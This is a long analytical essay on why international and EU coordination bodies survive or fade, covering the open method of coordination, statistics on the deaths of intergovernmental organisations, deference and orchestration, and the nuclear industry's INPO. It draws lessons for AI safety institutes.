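The European Commission's *Third Annual Report on Migration and Integration* (2007) says that every member state was by then taking an active part in the contact points. It also describes the network as effective, but this is the Commission's opinion of a network it organised. The network, the fund and the forum all have successors under new names. The Lisbon Treaty later gave this work a legal basis, but ruled out harmonising national laws.

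### Gender equality and culture

Gender equality in the European Research Area is a more recent test of coordination in a crowded field. *Strengthening a weak policy area through monitoring* (Wroblewski, 2026) compares the coordination method as its designers described it with what governments did between 2022 and 2024. In 2021, 25 of the 27 member states endorsed a declaration on gender equality, and 22 signed up to the gender equality action in the EU's research agenda. But only six included the action in a national action plan for 2022 to 2024. Nineteen countries, two of them outside the EU, answered a survey in spring 2024. Eight of them had no strategy document on gender equality in research, and 14 gave information on at least one concrete measure.

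The governments had no binding targets, and they interpreted the same goals differently. To make research careers fairer, one country wanted more women in management, another more transparent hiring, and a third more women professors. The Commission still measures progress mainly by the share of women in the most senior academic posts. Latvia, Romania, Lithuania and Bulgaria are among the leaders on this indicator, although they are not near the top of broader rankings of gender equality.

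The Commission left it to a project paid for by its research programme to collect the extra data needed to find out which policies worked. Wroblewski suspects that countries described more concrete measures on topics where the project had given ministries practical help. If so, a few people with time to work on the subject made some difference. Her paper comes from the same project and recommends more monitoring, so she has a stake in the answer. But the small number of national plans supports her conclusion that governments have only partly implemented the OMC, regardless of her view of monitoring.

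The EU introduced an OMC for culture in 2008, when the method was already losing its appeal. Psychogiopoulou describes the cultural OMC as particularly light and lacking some of the method's key features. She thinks this helped it become a principal instrument of EU cultural cooperation, because it left governments free to make their own policies. In *A few sparks of inspiration*, Mattocks studied one priority from the 2011–2014 work plan and found that the process had limited influence on domestic policy.

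### Which cases fit?

The entries on existing procedures in the table are rough judgements, as Gornitzka's were.

| Policy area | EU procedures at the start | Legal basis | Responsible host | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Some | Treaty chapter on coordination, from 1997 | Employment Committee and Commission | Continues within the European Semester |
| Social inclusion | Few | General treaty article on cooperation | Social Protection Committee | Committee survives, process diluted |
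| Health care | Few on how countries run their health systems | Specific treaty article only from 2009 | Social Protection Committee | Split between several processes |
| Workplace safety | Many, with dense legislation | Power to legislate | Small Commission division | Assorted soft procedures, not a coherent system |
| Immigration and asylum | Few | Power to legislate, from 1999 | None that governments accepted | OMC not taken up; laws instead |
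| Integration of immigrants | Few | Specific treaty article only from 2009 | Commission and national contact points | Continues under new names |
| Culture | Few | Power to support national policies only | Commission | Continues in a light form |
| Gender equality in research | Many | Treaty article on research | Research policy forum and a funded project | Partly implemented |

Culture and immigrant integration fit the saturation account well, since both had few procedures and got their own structures. Gender equality fits too, because it became one action among many on a full research agenda. Employment, social inclusion and health care fit at first, but the account does not explain why the European Semester took over so much of their work while education kept its process. Workplace safety fits only in that no distinct new coordination structure appeared.

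Immigration does not fit the pattern. Interior ministries had run their own committees on immigration throughout the 1990s, so one could argue that the field had more institutions than its laws suggest and that the pattern still holds, but that argument risks being circular.

### Four rival explanations

Saturation, treaty powers, an ambitious Commission department, money to distribute and a threat from another policy area could each explain why education and research went different ways. Comparing the two cases cannot separate these explanations because they differ on all five factors. Education had few procedures, weak treaty powers, an eager department, little money and a rival moving in, while research was roughly the opposite in each respect. Policy areas with a different mix of these factors are more informative.

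A clear legal basis in the treaties does not seem to make officials keener on the open method of coordination (OMC). De Witte noticed that the treaty articles on health, industry and research describe the OMC without naming it, yet the Commission's web pages on these subjects did not mention it. The pages on education, culture and social protection did, although the treaty articles on those subjects do not describe it. It seems more likely that soft coordination becomes established where governments have ruled out common laws, as in education, culture and the integration of immigrants. Immigration policy only partly supports this, because governments could legislate on it and did. But at the time they could do so only by unanimous agreement, which de la Rosa thinks leaves room for an OMC.

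An ambitious Commission department is not enough to win governments over. The Commission published proposals for both immigration and asylum, and governments did not take them up. But weak administrative support can do damage. Workplace safety had an under-resourced division, gender equality relied on an outside project, and the soft procedures never became a working system in either area.

**Money.** Kaiser and Prange thought the OMC was promising where several levels of government hold money and power, and where national systems differ widely in structure and performance. Research was their main example, but the CREST process produced little coordination, and EU funding may have hindered it. In immigrant integration, however, a fund was introduced five years after the first contact points and probably gave officials another reason to keep taking part. Funding can also influence institutions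 without the OMC. Under the EU's current research programme, universities and other public research organisations need a gender equality plan to qualify for funding.

When another process threatens their own, officials have a reason to defend it, but they may lose. Education officials held off the employment strategy, but social protection officials were still defending their process in 2017, after the European Semester had taken over much of its work.

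Even this larger set of cases is not conclusive. The cases are not independent, because the same financial crisis and the same European Semester affected several of them. Researchers also tend to study processes that got going, and we know that coordination on immigration failed only because the Commission published its proposals. The evidence favours the view that a field with few procedures leaves room for a new structure, but that governments must also prefer coordination to law and somebody must have the staff to run it.

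### Did the method achieve anything?

Researchers disagree about whether the open method of coordination (OMC) works partly because they ask different questions. Büchs (2009) found that optimists mostly ask whether and how the OMC influences national policy, whereas pessimists ask whether it strengthens European welfare states. She argues that it can spread ideas and help governments learn, but that other pressures limit what governments do with those ideas, so it is largely ineffective at preventing welfare cuts.

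*Rethinking the Open Method of Coordination* (Tamtik, 2012) reviews evidence for and against the method's effectiveness. In employment and social inclusion, Jonathan Zeitlin found that the OMC had brought ideas such as lifelong learning into national debates, improved cooperation between parts of government, and helped make statistics comparable. Sandra Kröger found no significant effects on social policy in France and Germany, where the changes had begun before governments introduced their national action plans.

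Both may be right, since a ministry can adopt a new idea without changing benefit payments. On policy change, Kröger's evidence seems stronger because of the timing. Tamtik prefers to judge the OMC by how it changes discussion, networks and learning over long periods. That standard is reasonable because policy changes slowly and its causes are hard to trace, but it makes failure hard to detect, since almost any long series of meetings will change participants' networks.

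Borrás and Radaelli (2010), in *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination*, reviewed the literature and called the OMC's record mixed. They attributed most of the problems to a mismatch between aims and tools. Targets and monitoring from above made it harder for governments to experiment, and when governments wanted their policies to converge, they had no good way to deal with a country that did not cooperate. They recommend asking how uncertain people are about what works and how much one country's policy affects the others. Depending on the answers, governments might use the OMC for learning, for convergence, to support another method, or not at all.

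People also disagree about whether the method is still in use. De la Rosa searched the EU's legal database and found 29 references to the OMC in 2000, 127 in 2003, and five documents that mentioned it in 2016. Yet *The Open Method of Coordination – Obstinate or Obsolete?* argues that coordination is far from obsolete, because the EU has developed and consolidated its techniques in the Semester. The Semester has kept the method's steps, but less of its purpose. In health care, the aim shifted from comparing good practice towards monitoring budgets.

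### Weakness as an advantage

It is not obvious why officials kept taking part when the results were so modest. According to *Informality as a resource* (Gain, 2024), the EU's lack of formal power over education was itself useful, whereas other researchers had described European cooperation in education as growing despite it. Gain observed meetings of the education working groups and interviewed key participants, and argues that the groups' distance from formal decision-making opened up possibilities for the EU. The groups write reports on "good practices", while ordinary EU lawmaking ends in votes and binding decisions. These reports can prompt people in national education systems to think differently without obliging them to do anything.

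De Witte's description of the groups fits this. Their reports typically contain "guiding principles" for governments, but no EU institution turns these into a formal legal instrument. A government that dislikes a principle can ignore it, and so has little reason to stop the discussion.

Gain's argument better explains why governments tolerate such groups than which ones last. The social inclusion process, for example, was also non-binding, but the Semester still diluted it.

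### What carries over to AI?

EU coordination had support that most international AI bodies lack. The Commission provided a permanent secretariat, and reports were due on fixed dates, though governments sometimes missed them. Membership changed little from year to year, and no government was likely to leave the EU to avoid a reporting exercise. The international network of AI safety institutes, by contrast, started without rules on leadership or voting.

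Another difference is that education ministries could get most of the information they needed from their own schools, while an AI safety institute needs access to models that belong to private companies. Most of the leading companies are in the United States or China. AI also changes much faster than education. The benchmark for school dropouts that ministers chose in 2003 was still useful in 2010, but a test for AI models can become useless within a year or two if every new model passes it.

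The finding that carries over best to AI is that a process's survival is poor evidence of its results, since officials anywhere may keep it going out of habit or to protect their department. The need for a responsible unit with its own staff should also carry over. If an agency gives AI testing to people who already have full-time jobs, the testing could end up like the gender equality action, with broad support on paper but few people checking what happens.

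Saturation still helps in guessing where new AI work will be housed, but the host's capacity matters as well as its mandates. A standards agency with engineers available is a much better host than a regulator with a long rulebook and a tiny AI team. The history of employment and social inclusion policy also suggests that an AI body that has a subject to itself today may face a stronger competitor in ten years, or sooner if AI policy moves faster.

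The protective effect of routine probably carries over to AI only in part. It took about five years before every education ministry reported in the standard format. If an AI body spent five years perfecting one set of tests, hardly anyone would still be using the models they were designed for. It could instead make its meetings, staff exchanges and ways of sharing results routine while the tests keep changing, as the education groups kept their routines while their topics changed.

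Gain's argument about informality applies much better to discussions between officials than to model testing. Governments may talk more openly in a forum without power. But an institute that lacks power can test models only if companies agree to give it access, and a company with trade secrets and competitors has more to lose from openness than an education ministry does.

The immigration case is relevant mainly within countries and the EU, where lawmakers can choose binding rules over a voluntary process. Governments may ignore a voluntary process if they would rather legislate or keep full control, and parliaments may suspect it is meant to delay a law. The parallel is weaker for international AI forums because there is no world legislature that could choose binding rules.

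By Borrás and Radaelli's criteria, AI safety is hard to coordinate. Nobody is sure which tests and safeguards work, which favours open-ended learning. But a dangerous model released in one country could harm people in all the others, which favours common rules and checks. The OMC was meant to serve both aims and often served neither well, as in CREST's working groups. An AI forum might work better if it kept technical discussions separate from negotiations over commitments, so that experts could admit what their tests miss without weakening their government's position.

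## What do counts of international organisations show about who survives?

The EU has too few policy areas to separate the effect of crowding from the other likely causes. Political scientists who study intergovernmental organisations, which governments create by treaty or a similar agreement, have several hundred cases going back to 1815. That is enough to estimate how survival varies with age, staff, membership and the number of similar organisations, but hardly any of the cases resemble an AI safety institute.

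### How many have ended?

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) counts organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Of the 561 that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ended by 2015. Many scholars had assumed that such organisations rarely end, because they are costly to set up, governments get used to them, and their staff look for new tasks when the old ones run out.

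Of the organisations that ended, governments replaced 61 with a successor that had a substantially different membership or mandate, dissolved 58, and merged 40 into others. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted another 48 as dead after ten years without activity. Four ended when their founding treaties expired, and the remaining cases are unclear. So in nearly half the cases, another organisation took over at least part of the work. Technical and scientific organisations were the most likely to be replaced or merged, while security and economic ones were more often dissolved or fell into disuse.

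Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, distinguished between death, replacement and integration into another organisation. They sampled 150 of the 534 organisations in the field's standard dataset, balancing the sample by subject and region and making sure to include a few prominent ones such as the UN and NATO. Reinsberg (2024), in *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*, used all 534 and did not count continuing under a new name as death.

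Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, looked only at international economic organisations since 1950, but distinguished those that function from "zombies", her word for those that are more or less dormant. Zombies are hard to classify in a count that records organisations only as alive or dead. For example, the Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012, so under the ten-year rule it would count as dead and then alive again.

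| Study | Organisations | What counts as death | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561, founded 1815–2005 | Dissolution, expiry, replacement, merger or ten years of inactivity | 39% dead by 2015 |
| Reinsberg | 534, founded 1815–2014 | Fewer than three members, no secretariat, or no meeting for ten years | 26% dead |
| Debre and Dijkstra | Sample of 150, 1815–2014 | The same, unless another organisation took over the work | 24% dead, 11% replaced, 6% integrated |
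| Gray | Economic organisations since 1950 | Death, with zombies counted separately | 10% dead, 38% zombies |

Counts of international organisations put the share that have died at between 10% and 39%. The samples differ, but much of the gap comes from how each researcher treated successors and zombies. Any single death rate therefore depends on whether a merger is counted as a failure.

### The dangerous years

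The organisations that died in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count had lasted 23 years on average. That average leaves out organisations that still exist, so it isn't the life expectancy of a new one. Debre and Dijkstra's estimate includes the survivors and puts the median lifetime at about 65 years.

Young organisations are more likely to die than old ones. Sociologists call this the liability of newness and offer several explanations. The staff of a new organisation have not yet settled who does what, outsiders have little reason to trust it, and nobody has adapted their own work to its rules. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that the chance of surviving falls fairly fast in the first three decades and levels off at about 50 years. In Debre and Dijkstra's sample, the risk of dying levels off at around 40 years.

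"Infant mortality", a common name for this pattern, is slightly misleading because organisations were more likely to end in their second decade than in their first. Of the 218 that ended, 22% did so within ten years of founding and 51% within twenty. About 8% of all 561 organisations therefore ended in their first decade, and about 12% of the remainder in their second. A government that has just spent years negotiating a treaty is unlikely to abandon it at once, and the first budget pays the staff for a while. The risk seems to grow once the founders have moved on.

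It is also not clear that organisations get stronger with age. Suppose governments set up 100 bodies, half of them weak, with a 10% chance of dying each year, and half strong, with a 1% chance. The death rate in the first year is 5.5%. Twenty years later most of the weak bodies have gone, and the death rate among the rest is about 2.2%, although no body has become less likely to die. Published death rates probably reflect both the loss of weak bodies and some real strengthening, and the rates alone are not enough to separate the two.

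Of the 47 international organisations that existed in 1914, 16 ended during the First World War or in the decade after it. Those that ended were 22 years old on average when the war began and the survivors were 23, so age made no visible difference. The survivors had twice as many members on average, 14 against seven.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also suggests that some old organisations last because they were first. An early organisation can win funding, attract experts and write the standards that later ones have to follow, and governments that have adopted those standards find it hard to switch. The International Telecommunication Union, which now competes with other bodies to set AI standards, dates from 1865. The result is a stable core of old organisations, while newer ones come and go.

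### Why a few neighbours might help

The liability of newness comes from organisational ecology, a branch of sociology that Michael Hannan and John Freeman developed from the 1970s. It studies organisations of one kind, such as newspapers or trade unions, as a population, to explain what makes them more or less common. According to this theory, most organisations change slowly, so a population changes mainly because new organisations appear and old ones die.

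Each organisation needs a niche, meaning a combination of funders, members and tasks that can support it. Two organisations that rely on the same ministry for money and the same experts for advice share a niche and compete.

Ecologists of organisations also think that the number of similar bodies, which they call density, affects survival in two opposite ways. The first bodies of a new kind have to explain what they are. As more appear, ministers, recruits and journalists come to take the form for granted, which makes each body safer. The early additions help most, because one more example adds little once everybody recognises the form. More bodies also means more competition, which grows slowly at first and then faster because each new body is a possible rival to all the existing ones. Ten bodies make 45 possible pairs of rivals, and 100 make 4,950.

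A standard way to write this is:

$$\text{death rate} \propto \exp(-aN + bN^2)$$

Here N is the number of similar bodies, and a and b are positive numbers that researchers estimate from data. The term with a represents growing acceptance, which lowers the death rate, and the term with b represents competition, which raises it. Acceptance has the larger effect at small N, so the death rate falls until N = a/(2b) and then rises.

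With invented values of a = 0.04 and b = 0.0004, the death rate is lowest at 50 bodies. The table shows the death rate relative to its value when N is zero.

| Number of similar bodies (N) | −aN + bN² | Relative death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.36 | 0.70 |
| 50 | −1.00 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 120 | 0.96 | 2.61 |

When the number of bodies grows from 10 to 50, the risk that any one of them will not survive falls by nearly half. At 100 bodies the risk is back to its level at 10, and at 120 it is more than two and a half times that level.

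The effect of adding another institution depends on which bodies count as similar. With these invented values, it would make the existing ones safer if the population is the around a dozen government AI safety institutes, but would put them all at greater risk if the population is the more than a hundred institutions concerned with AI governance. Nobody has estimated a and b for AI bodies, and too few have closed so far for anyone to do it well. The formula is useful mainly as a warning that the effect of crowding can change direction.

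Abbott, Green and Keohane (2016) use these ideas in *Organizational Ecology and Institutional Change in Global Governance* to explain why governments now create fewer formal organisations while informal networks and private standard-setters multiply. They argue that intergovernmental organisations work in a crowded field with little room for more. Private organisations are cheap to start and can change course quickly, so they look for niches with little competition. In an earlier paper, *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Strategies*, they argued that established organisations make the crowding worse by defending their areas of work and expanding into whatever space is left.

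Abbott and colleagues take their main evidence from climate policy and present it as a check that their argument is plausible. The argument fits the figures on new organisations, since governments founded fewer in the late 1980s and the 1990s than in the 1960s. But it is mostly about how many organisations appear and how fast each kind grows, so it doesn't follow that an organisation founded in a crowded field will die sooner.

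### Does crowding shorten lives?

About 18% of existing international organisations ended in the 1990s, compared with 5% in the 1980s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thought growing competition might be part of the reason. However, the end of the Cold War also led to the end of several organisations in this period, including the Warsaw Pact.

Debre and Dijkstra tested the idea by counting the organisations in each one's broad policy field and region. The count was not significantly related to whether an organisation died. In some versions of their analysis, an organisation with more competitors was somewhat more likely to be replaced by a new one, but the evidence was weak.

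Reinsberg measured crowding more closely and found that organisations that overlapped more with others survived more often, which contradicts the ecological view. He recorded which of nine subjects each organisation dealt with, such as health, trade or security, and which of eight tasks it performed, such as setting standards, monitoring or distributing money. For each pair of organisations, he multiplied their similarity in subjects by their similarity in tasks, then averaged the results for each organisation. The estimated chance of survival rises from 57.5% at the lowest overlap at founding in the data to 89.7% at the highest. Few organisations are at either extreme, so the difference between two typical ones would be much smaller.

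The relationship held only for overlap between organisations that shared some member states, and only where the most powerful states (the G7 countries, China and Russia) belonged to many of the overlapping organisations. Reinsberg's explanation is forum-shopping, in which a government takes each issue to whichever organisation is most likely to give it the answer it wants, and so has reason to keep several similar organisations going. He had also expected secretariats to help each other by sharing information and forming partnerships, but overlap between organisations without common members made no significant difference.

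Reinsberg says that his tests do not show causation. His measure of overlap also uses only nine subjects, so two organisations that both set technical standards can count as overlapping heavily even if they never deal with the same question. His results are therefore better evidence about organisations doing familiar work in familiar areas than about direct rivals for one mandate.

Abbott et al. and Reinsberg may both be right. In a crowded field, governments are likely to drop weak proposals for new organisations and found only those with determined backers. These organisations would then last longer, even if crowding did them some harm. The datasets cannot settle this because they begin with the founding of each organisation, and nobody has a full list of the proposals that governments dropped.

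Established organisations might either smother new ones in a crowded field or support them. The counts are slight evidence against smothering, at least if it means death. They don't rule out a slower kind, in which an organisation survives but doesn't work. Reinsberg found that 35 of 43 regional economic organisations had been "zombies" of this sort in at least one year. More overlap between organisations was associated with more zombies where powerful states were scarce, and with fewer where they were common. So a government without much money or staff may be able to keep a duplicate organisation in existence but not make it work.

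### Staff, rules and subject matter

Of the factors Debre and Dijkstra tested, secretariat size had the clearest relationship with whether an organisation died. Organisations with more than 50 staff had about a ninth of the risk of smaller ones in the analysis of the years since 1945, and a little under a quarter over the whole period since 1815. Only four large organisations in the sample died, three of them during upheavals on the scale of the Second World War and the end of the Cold War.

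The exception was the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which governments dissolved because its subject was changing fast and UNESCO was competing with it. This is only one case, but informatics is the closest subject to AI in the sample. The case suggests that plenty of staff may not be enough for an organisation to survive when its field changes quickly and an established organisation competes for the same work.

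Staff might help an organisation survive by finding compromises between governments, learning things that governments need to know, and looking for money elsewhere. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency's staff persuaded other countries to pay more. Gray found that economic organisations were also more likely to be truly active if they could attract talented people and act with some independence.

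But the causation may run the other way. Governments give staff to organisations they value, and good people prefer to work at active organisations. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and claim only that staff and survival are correlated.

The staff figures are also incomplete. Debre and Dijkstra had exact numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that failed. In those cases, they classed an organisation as small if older reference books gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so some dead organisations may look small because they left few records. They also checked old yearbooks to see whether organisations had shrunk before dying, and found that nearly all had stayed on the same side of the 50-person line. That check does not resolve the problem of missing records.

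The threshold of 50 staff is a rough dividing line. It was about the median in the sample, and Debre and Dijkstra thought it reasonably separated secretariats that mainly organise meetings from those that also work on policy. An AI safety institute with 30 engineers who test models would fall below it, but is quite different from a secretariat with 30 interpreters and conference planners.

Flexible rules made little difference to whether organisations survived, though many scholars had expected them to help. Debre and Dijkstra looked at whether the founding treaty let members withdraw, left the mandate vague, or provided for amendments or an end date. None of these was significantly related to death or replacement. But organisations that used majority voting were at high risk for roughly their first ten years, and after that they did better than those that needed consensus.

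This is weak evidence against flexibility. The sample contained only 36 deaths, too few to detect anything but a strong effect, and organisations can be flexible in practice without written clauses. The EU's education process survived by changing its topics and working groups, without needing a treaty clause to do so. Debre and Dijkstra wonder whether their result casts doubt on networks and other informal arrangements, but their sample included none.

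Organisations that could settle disputes or enforce decisions had less than a fifth of the replacement risk of those that could not, presumably because governments did not want to negotiate these powers again. It is unclear whether the powers also made organisations less likely to cease to exist. Organisations were more likely to be replaced the more their members disagreed.

Subject matter also affected survival. The First World War ended only two of the 19 technical organisations that existed in 1914, compared with six of the ten economic ones and both security ones. Governments at war still want letters delivered and weights to be consistent. Yet a technical subject can become political. A conference on common standards for European railways formally survived the war but could do very little, because trains had carried armies and France and Germany were fighting for control of the conference.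 It dissolved in 1938. Testing AI models for their usefulness in cyberattacks is technical work that could become political in much the same way.

Global organisations lasted longer than regional ones. About 28% of global organisations have ended, compared with 41% of regional ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model gives a much larger gap, with European organisations seven times as likely to end as global ones at any given time. This figure is hard to interpret because the model compares organisations with the same membership rules, and almost no regional organisation is open to all states.

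Researchers disagree about how much outside shocks affect whether organisations survive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What Kills International Organizations?*, found that they were a leading factor in organisations' deaths. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect of wars between members, economic decline or shifts in power, and think that shocks mainly kill small organisations. But about a quarter of existing organisations ended in the 1930s and 29% in the 1940s, which makes it hard to believe that shocks matter so little. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, also identified 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, although major organisations die much less often than minor ones.

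The loss of a single member is usually less serious. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2022), one departure can have no effect on how long an organisation lasts, while several together raise the risk that it will end. If the strongest country in a region leaves, the shock may even lead the remaining members to reform the organisation.

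### National agencies and informal forums

None of the new AI safety institutes, nor their network, would appear in these datasets. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out informal arrangements, partly because it is hard to tell when they have ended, and bodies set up by other international organisations. Shanks, Jacobson and Kaplan included the latter in an earlier count, covering 1981 to 1992, and found that they ceased to exist at a significantly higher rate than organisations that governments founded directly. This may be because a parent organisation can close its offshoots without negotiating a new treaty.

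Treaty organisations have a survival advantage, regardless of their usefulness, because formally closing one requires its members to agree. Reinsberg points out that they will not agree as long as a couple of them still find the organisation useful. An organisation may therefore survive because nobody makes the effort to end it, which probably explains many of the organisations Gray calls zombies.

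A national institute has less of this protection, because its own government can close it, rename it or leave it out of the next budget. Research on national agencies is therefore a better guide to its survival than research on treaty organisations. Debre and Dijkstra cite Lewis (2002), who found that an agency is more likely to be abolished when its opponents come to power. A change of government is thus probably much more dangerous for an AI safety institute than for an organisation with 50 member states.

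Informal forums are likely to go dormant without ever closing, so counting closures would overstate how long they last. Philipp Pattberg and colleagues ran into this problem when they tracked the public-private partnerships for sustainable development that governments, companies and campaign groups registered with the UN around the 2002 Johannesburg summit. Many were still on the register but showed little sign of activity.

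In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray has since proposed a measure that suits such cases better. It compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record and sorts the results into life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. A forum that used to meet twice a year and now meets every other year would count as declining long before anyone declared it dead. However, most AI bodies have only two or three years of past activity to compare with.

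## How do a new body and the established ones settle who does what?

Two organisations can work on the same question for decades, but somebody has to settle which one writes the rules, which one collects the information and whose view counts when they disagree. Pratt (2015), in *Regulatory Coordination and Division of Labor in International Regime Complexes*, describes two problems with leaving this unsettled. Where rules conflict, companies and governments can pick whichever set suits them, and where mandates overlap, officials do the same work twice. Survival statistics show only whether an organisation lasted. Finding out how it and the established organisations settled their roles requires a theory of how governments choose between institutions, and cases detailed enough to test it.

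### Governments start with what they have

When a new problem comes up, governments usually try existing organisations before creating a new one. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013), in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, argue that they go through four options in order: use, select, change and create. They first use the organisation that everyone already associates with the problem, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) for a new virus. If several organisations would do, they select one. The United States and Canada, for example, could take a trade dispute either to their regional trade agreement or to the World Trade Organization. If no organisation fits, governments change the basic rules of an existing one. They create a new one only if that fails too.

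Jupille and colleagues assume that officials can know little, so they look at one option at a time and stop at the first that is good enough. In the standard theory, by contrast, governments foresee the consequences of every possible arrangement and choose the best. If Jupille and colleagues are right, a better design isn't enough to produce a new organisation, because the old one must also clearly fail. They expect the creation of new organisations to be rare and slow, and most likely after a major crisis. The Second World War, for example, led to the IMF, the World Bank and NATO.

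Jupille and colleagues studied cases from international trade since the nineteenth century, and their book concludes that these confirm the staying power of existing institutions. One of the failures they examine is the International Trade Organization. When more than 50 governments signed its charter in 1948, a provisional agreement on tariffs, the GATT, was already in operation. The US Congress never approved the charter, and the GATT turned out to be good enough for 47 years.

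The theory is hard to test because "good enough" is hard to measure in advance. One can say afterwards that an organisation met the threshold if governments kept it, or missed it if they replaced it. The prediction about crises is easier to test, because other people can date a crisis independently.

New organisations are also more common now than the theory suggests. Abbott and Faude (2020) argue in *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance* that governments no longer create new bodies only as a last resort, because they can now choose informal ones that are easy to set up, run, change or leave. E-IR's *Low-Cost Institutions* reports that over three decades the number of networks of officials from different countries grew from 25 to 141, and the number of informal organisations of governments from 27 to 72. Such bodies can't make binding rules or do much to enforce them, so they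 suit problems where governments have little temptation to cheat.

People are reluctant to abandon existing institutions, which hinders a new body at first but protects it once officials turn to it out of habit. An informal body gets less of this protection because its members can leave easily. But they can also change it quickly, which may save it when its original design fails.

### Accepting another body's rules

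Overlapping organisations can divide the work if one accepts the other's authority over part of it, which Pratt calls deference. In 2005, for example, the UN Security Council urged all states to follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an informal body that the G7 had set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. The Council has legal powers that the task force lacks, but the task force had already done the technical work. The task force started with a temporary mandate, which its members made open-ended in 2019.

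Pratt (2018), in *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, analysed more than 2,000 policy documents from organisations that deal with counterterrorism, intellectual property or election monitoring. On average, an organisation deferred to any one other organisation in its field in about 6% of its documents in a given year. Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to make rules on different parts of the field. Organisations with weaker member states tended to defer to those with more powerful ones.

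In Pratt's corrected results, the link with powerful members appeared in all three versions of the analysis. Deference was also more common between organisations that already deferred to each other. In two of the three versions, deference was more common when one organisation could make binding decisions and the other had technical expertise. Being a technical organisation made no consistent difference by itself, and budgets had no clear effect in either of the two versions that included them.

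These are correlations, so deference may not cause the division of work. Organisations that already deal with different questions may find it easier to accept each other's rules. Pratt also didn't study survival. But if his account is right, a new body should be safest when an organisation with legal power relies on its technical work, because closing the new body would leave a gap in that organisation's rules. Expertise that no such organisation needs would offer much less protection. A new body that mostly repeats what others have decided would be the easiest to close.

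### Working through a newer body

An established organisation can also get work done by supporting a newcomer, which Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) call orchestration in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*. Because the established organisation can't give orders, it looks for a body that already shares its goals. It then offers money or staff, or lends its authority through guidance and endorsement, and it can attach conditions to this support to influence what the other body does. *Orchestrating global governance* (2015) describes this as a chain, in which the orchestrator reaches its targets, such as companies or governments, through the body it supports, called the intermediary.

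In delegation, the organisation in charge grants authority and can take it away, so it can hire a capable contractor whose goals differ from its own. The usual problem is that the contractor neglects the work. An orchestrator has no such authority, so it has to choose a partner that shares its goals and accept that partner's limitations. In Kosovo after the war, for example, foreign donors worked with multi-ethnic groups that sincerely wanted reconciliation. According to Abbott and colleagues, the groups had little influence because their refusal to take sides made them unpopular with everyone.

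Support can also make the intermediary too strong to need its supporter. In the 1990s, European governments helped their banks grow so that foreign rivals couldn't buy them. Once the banks were large and international, many lobbied to move supervision from the national to the European level.

*WHO orchestrates?* (Hanrieder, 2015) compares two parts of WHO's work. In disease surveillance, where everyone regards WHO as the central organisation, new partners gave it more power and more freedom from its member states. In development aid, where WHO is one organisation among many, its attempts at orchestration increasingly failed. The comparison is useful because it holds the organisation constant, although the two fields differ in other ways. Abbott and colleagues add that WHO had built its networks for sharing news of outbreaks before some governments noticed, and that the networks' success against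 SARS persuaded governments to approve them.

*International Organizations as Orchestrators* is a larger set of case studies that includes the EU, the G20 and several UN bodies. The cases broadly confirm the theory, and suggest that governments often welcome orchestration because it gets something done without a strong new institution. The book's editors developed the theory, so this is weaker support than a test by outsiders would be.

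The newcomer's arrangement with the orchestrator should last as long as the orchestrator needs the work, has nobody else to do it and keeps supporting the newcomer. It should weaken if the orchestrator learns to do the work itself. Abbott and colleagues also warn that the arrangement can decay into meetings and gestures with little practical value.

### Nuclear operators and their regulator

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. Operators in Ohio had faced a similar fault 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on. A presidential commission concluded that the industry had focused on equipment and neglected the people who ran it.

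The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed every reactor and could shut one down, but it lacked detailed knowledge of how crews worked day to day and a way to make one company learn from another's mistakes. In December 1979, the electricity companies with nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to provide both. They funded it through membership dues and lent it engineers, and it also hired former officers of the nuclear navy.

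INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years to watch the operators at work and grade the plant. It shares the grade with the chief executives of the other companies but not with the public. In his 1994 book about INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that this pressure worked because an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all the companies.

Insurance gave the companies a more immediate reason to stay in INPO. After the accident, the NRC required them to carry insurance for the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The industry's mutual insurer, which the companies own, made INPO membership a condition of cover and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. So although INPO has no legal power, a company that left would have had trouble getting the insurance it needed to keep its licence.

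The regulator also came to rely on INPO. In 1985, the NRC endorsed INPO's system for accrediting training programmes and held off writing detailed rules of its own. A campaign group sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had required binding rules. The NRC issued them in 1993, but let companies meet them with INPO-accredited training. The lawsuit could have ended INPO's role in training, but the resulting rule gave that role a stronger legal basis.

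INPO's influence still depended on the regulator's power to punish. INPO had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the board of the plant's owner a harsh letter blaming senior management, and the company's leaders soon left. Rees described the NRC as a gorilla in the closet, which INPO could point to when persuasion failed.

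The NRC acted much like the orchestrator described in the theories, although the companies themselves had created the intermediary, INPO. The NRC gave INPO endorsement instead of money, and could always fall back on its own inspectors. The arrangement has lasted more than 45 years.

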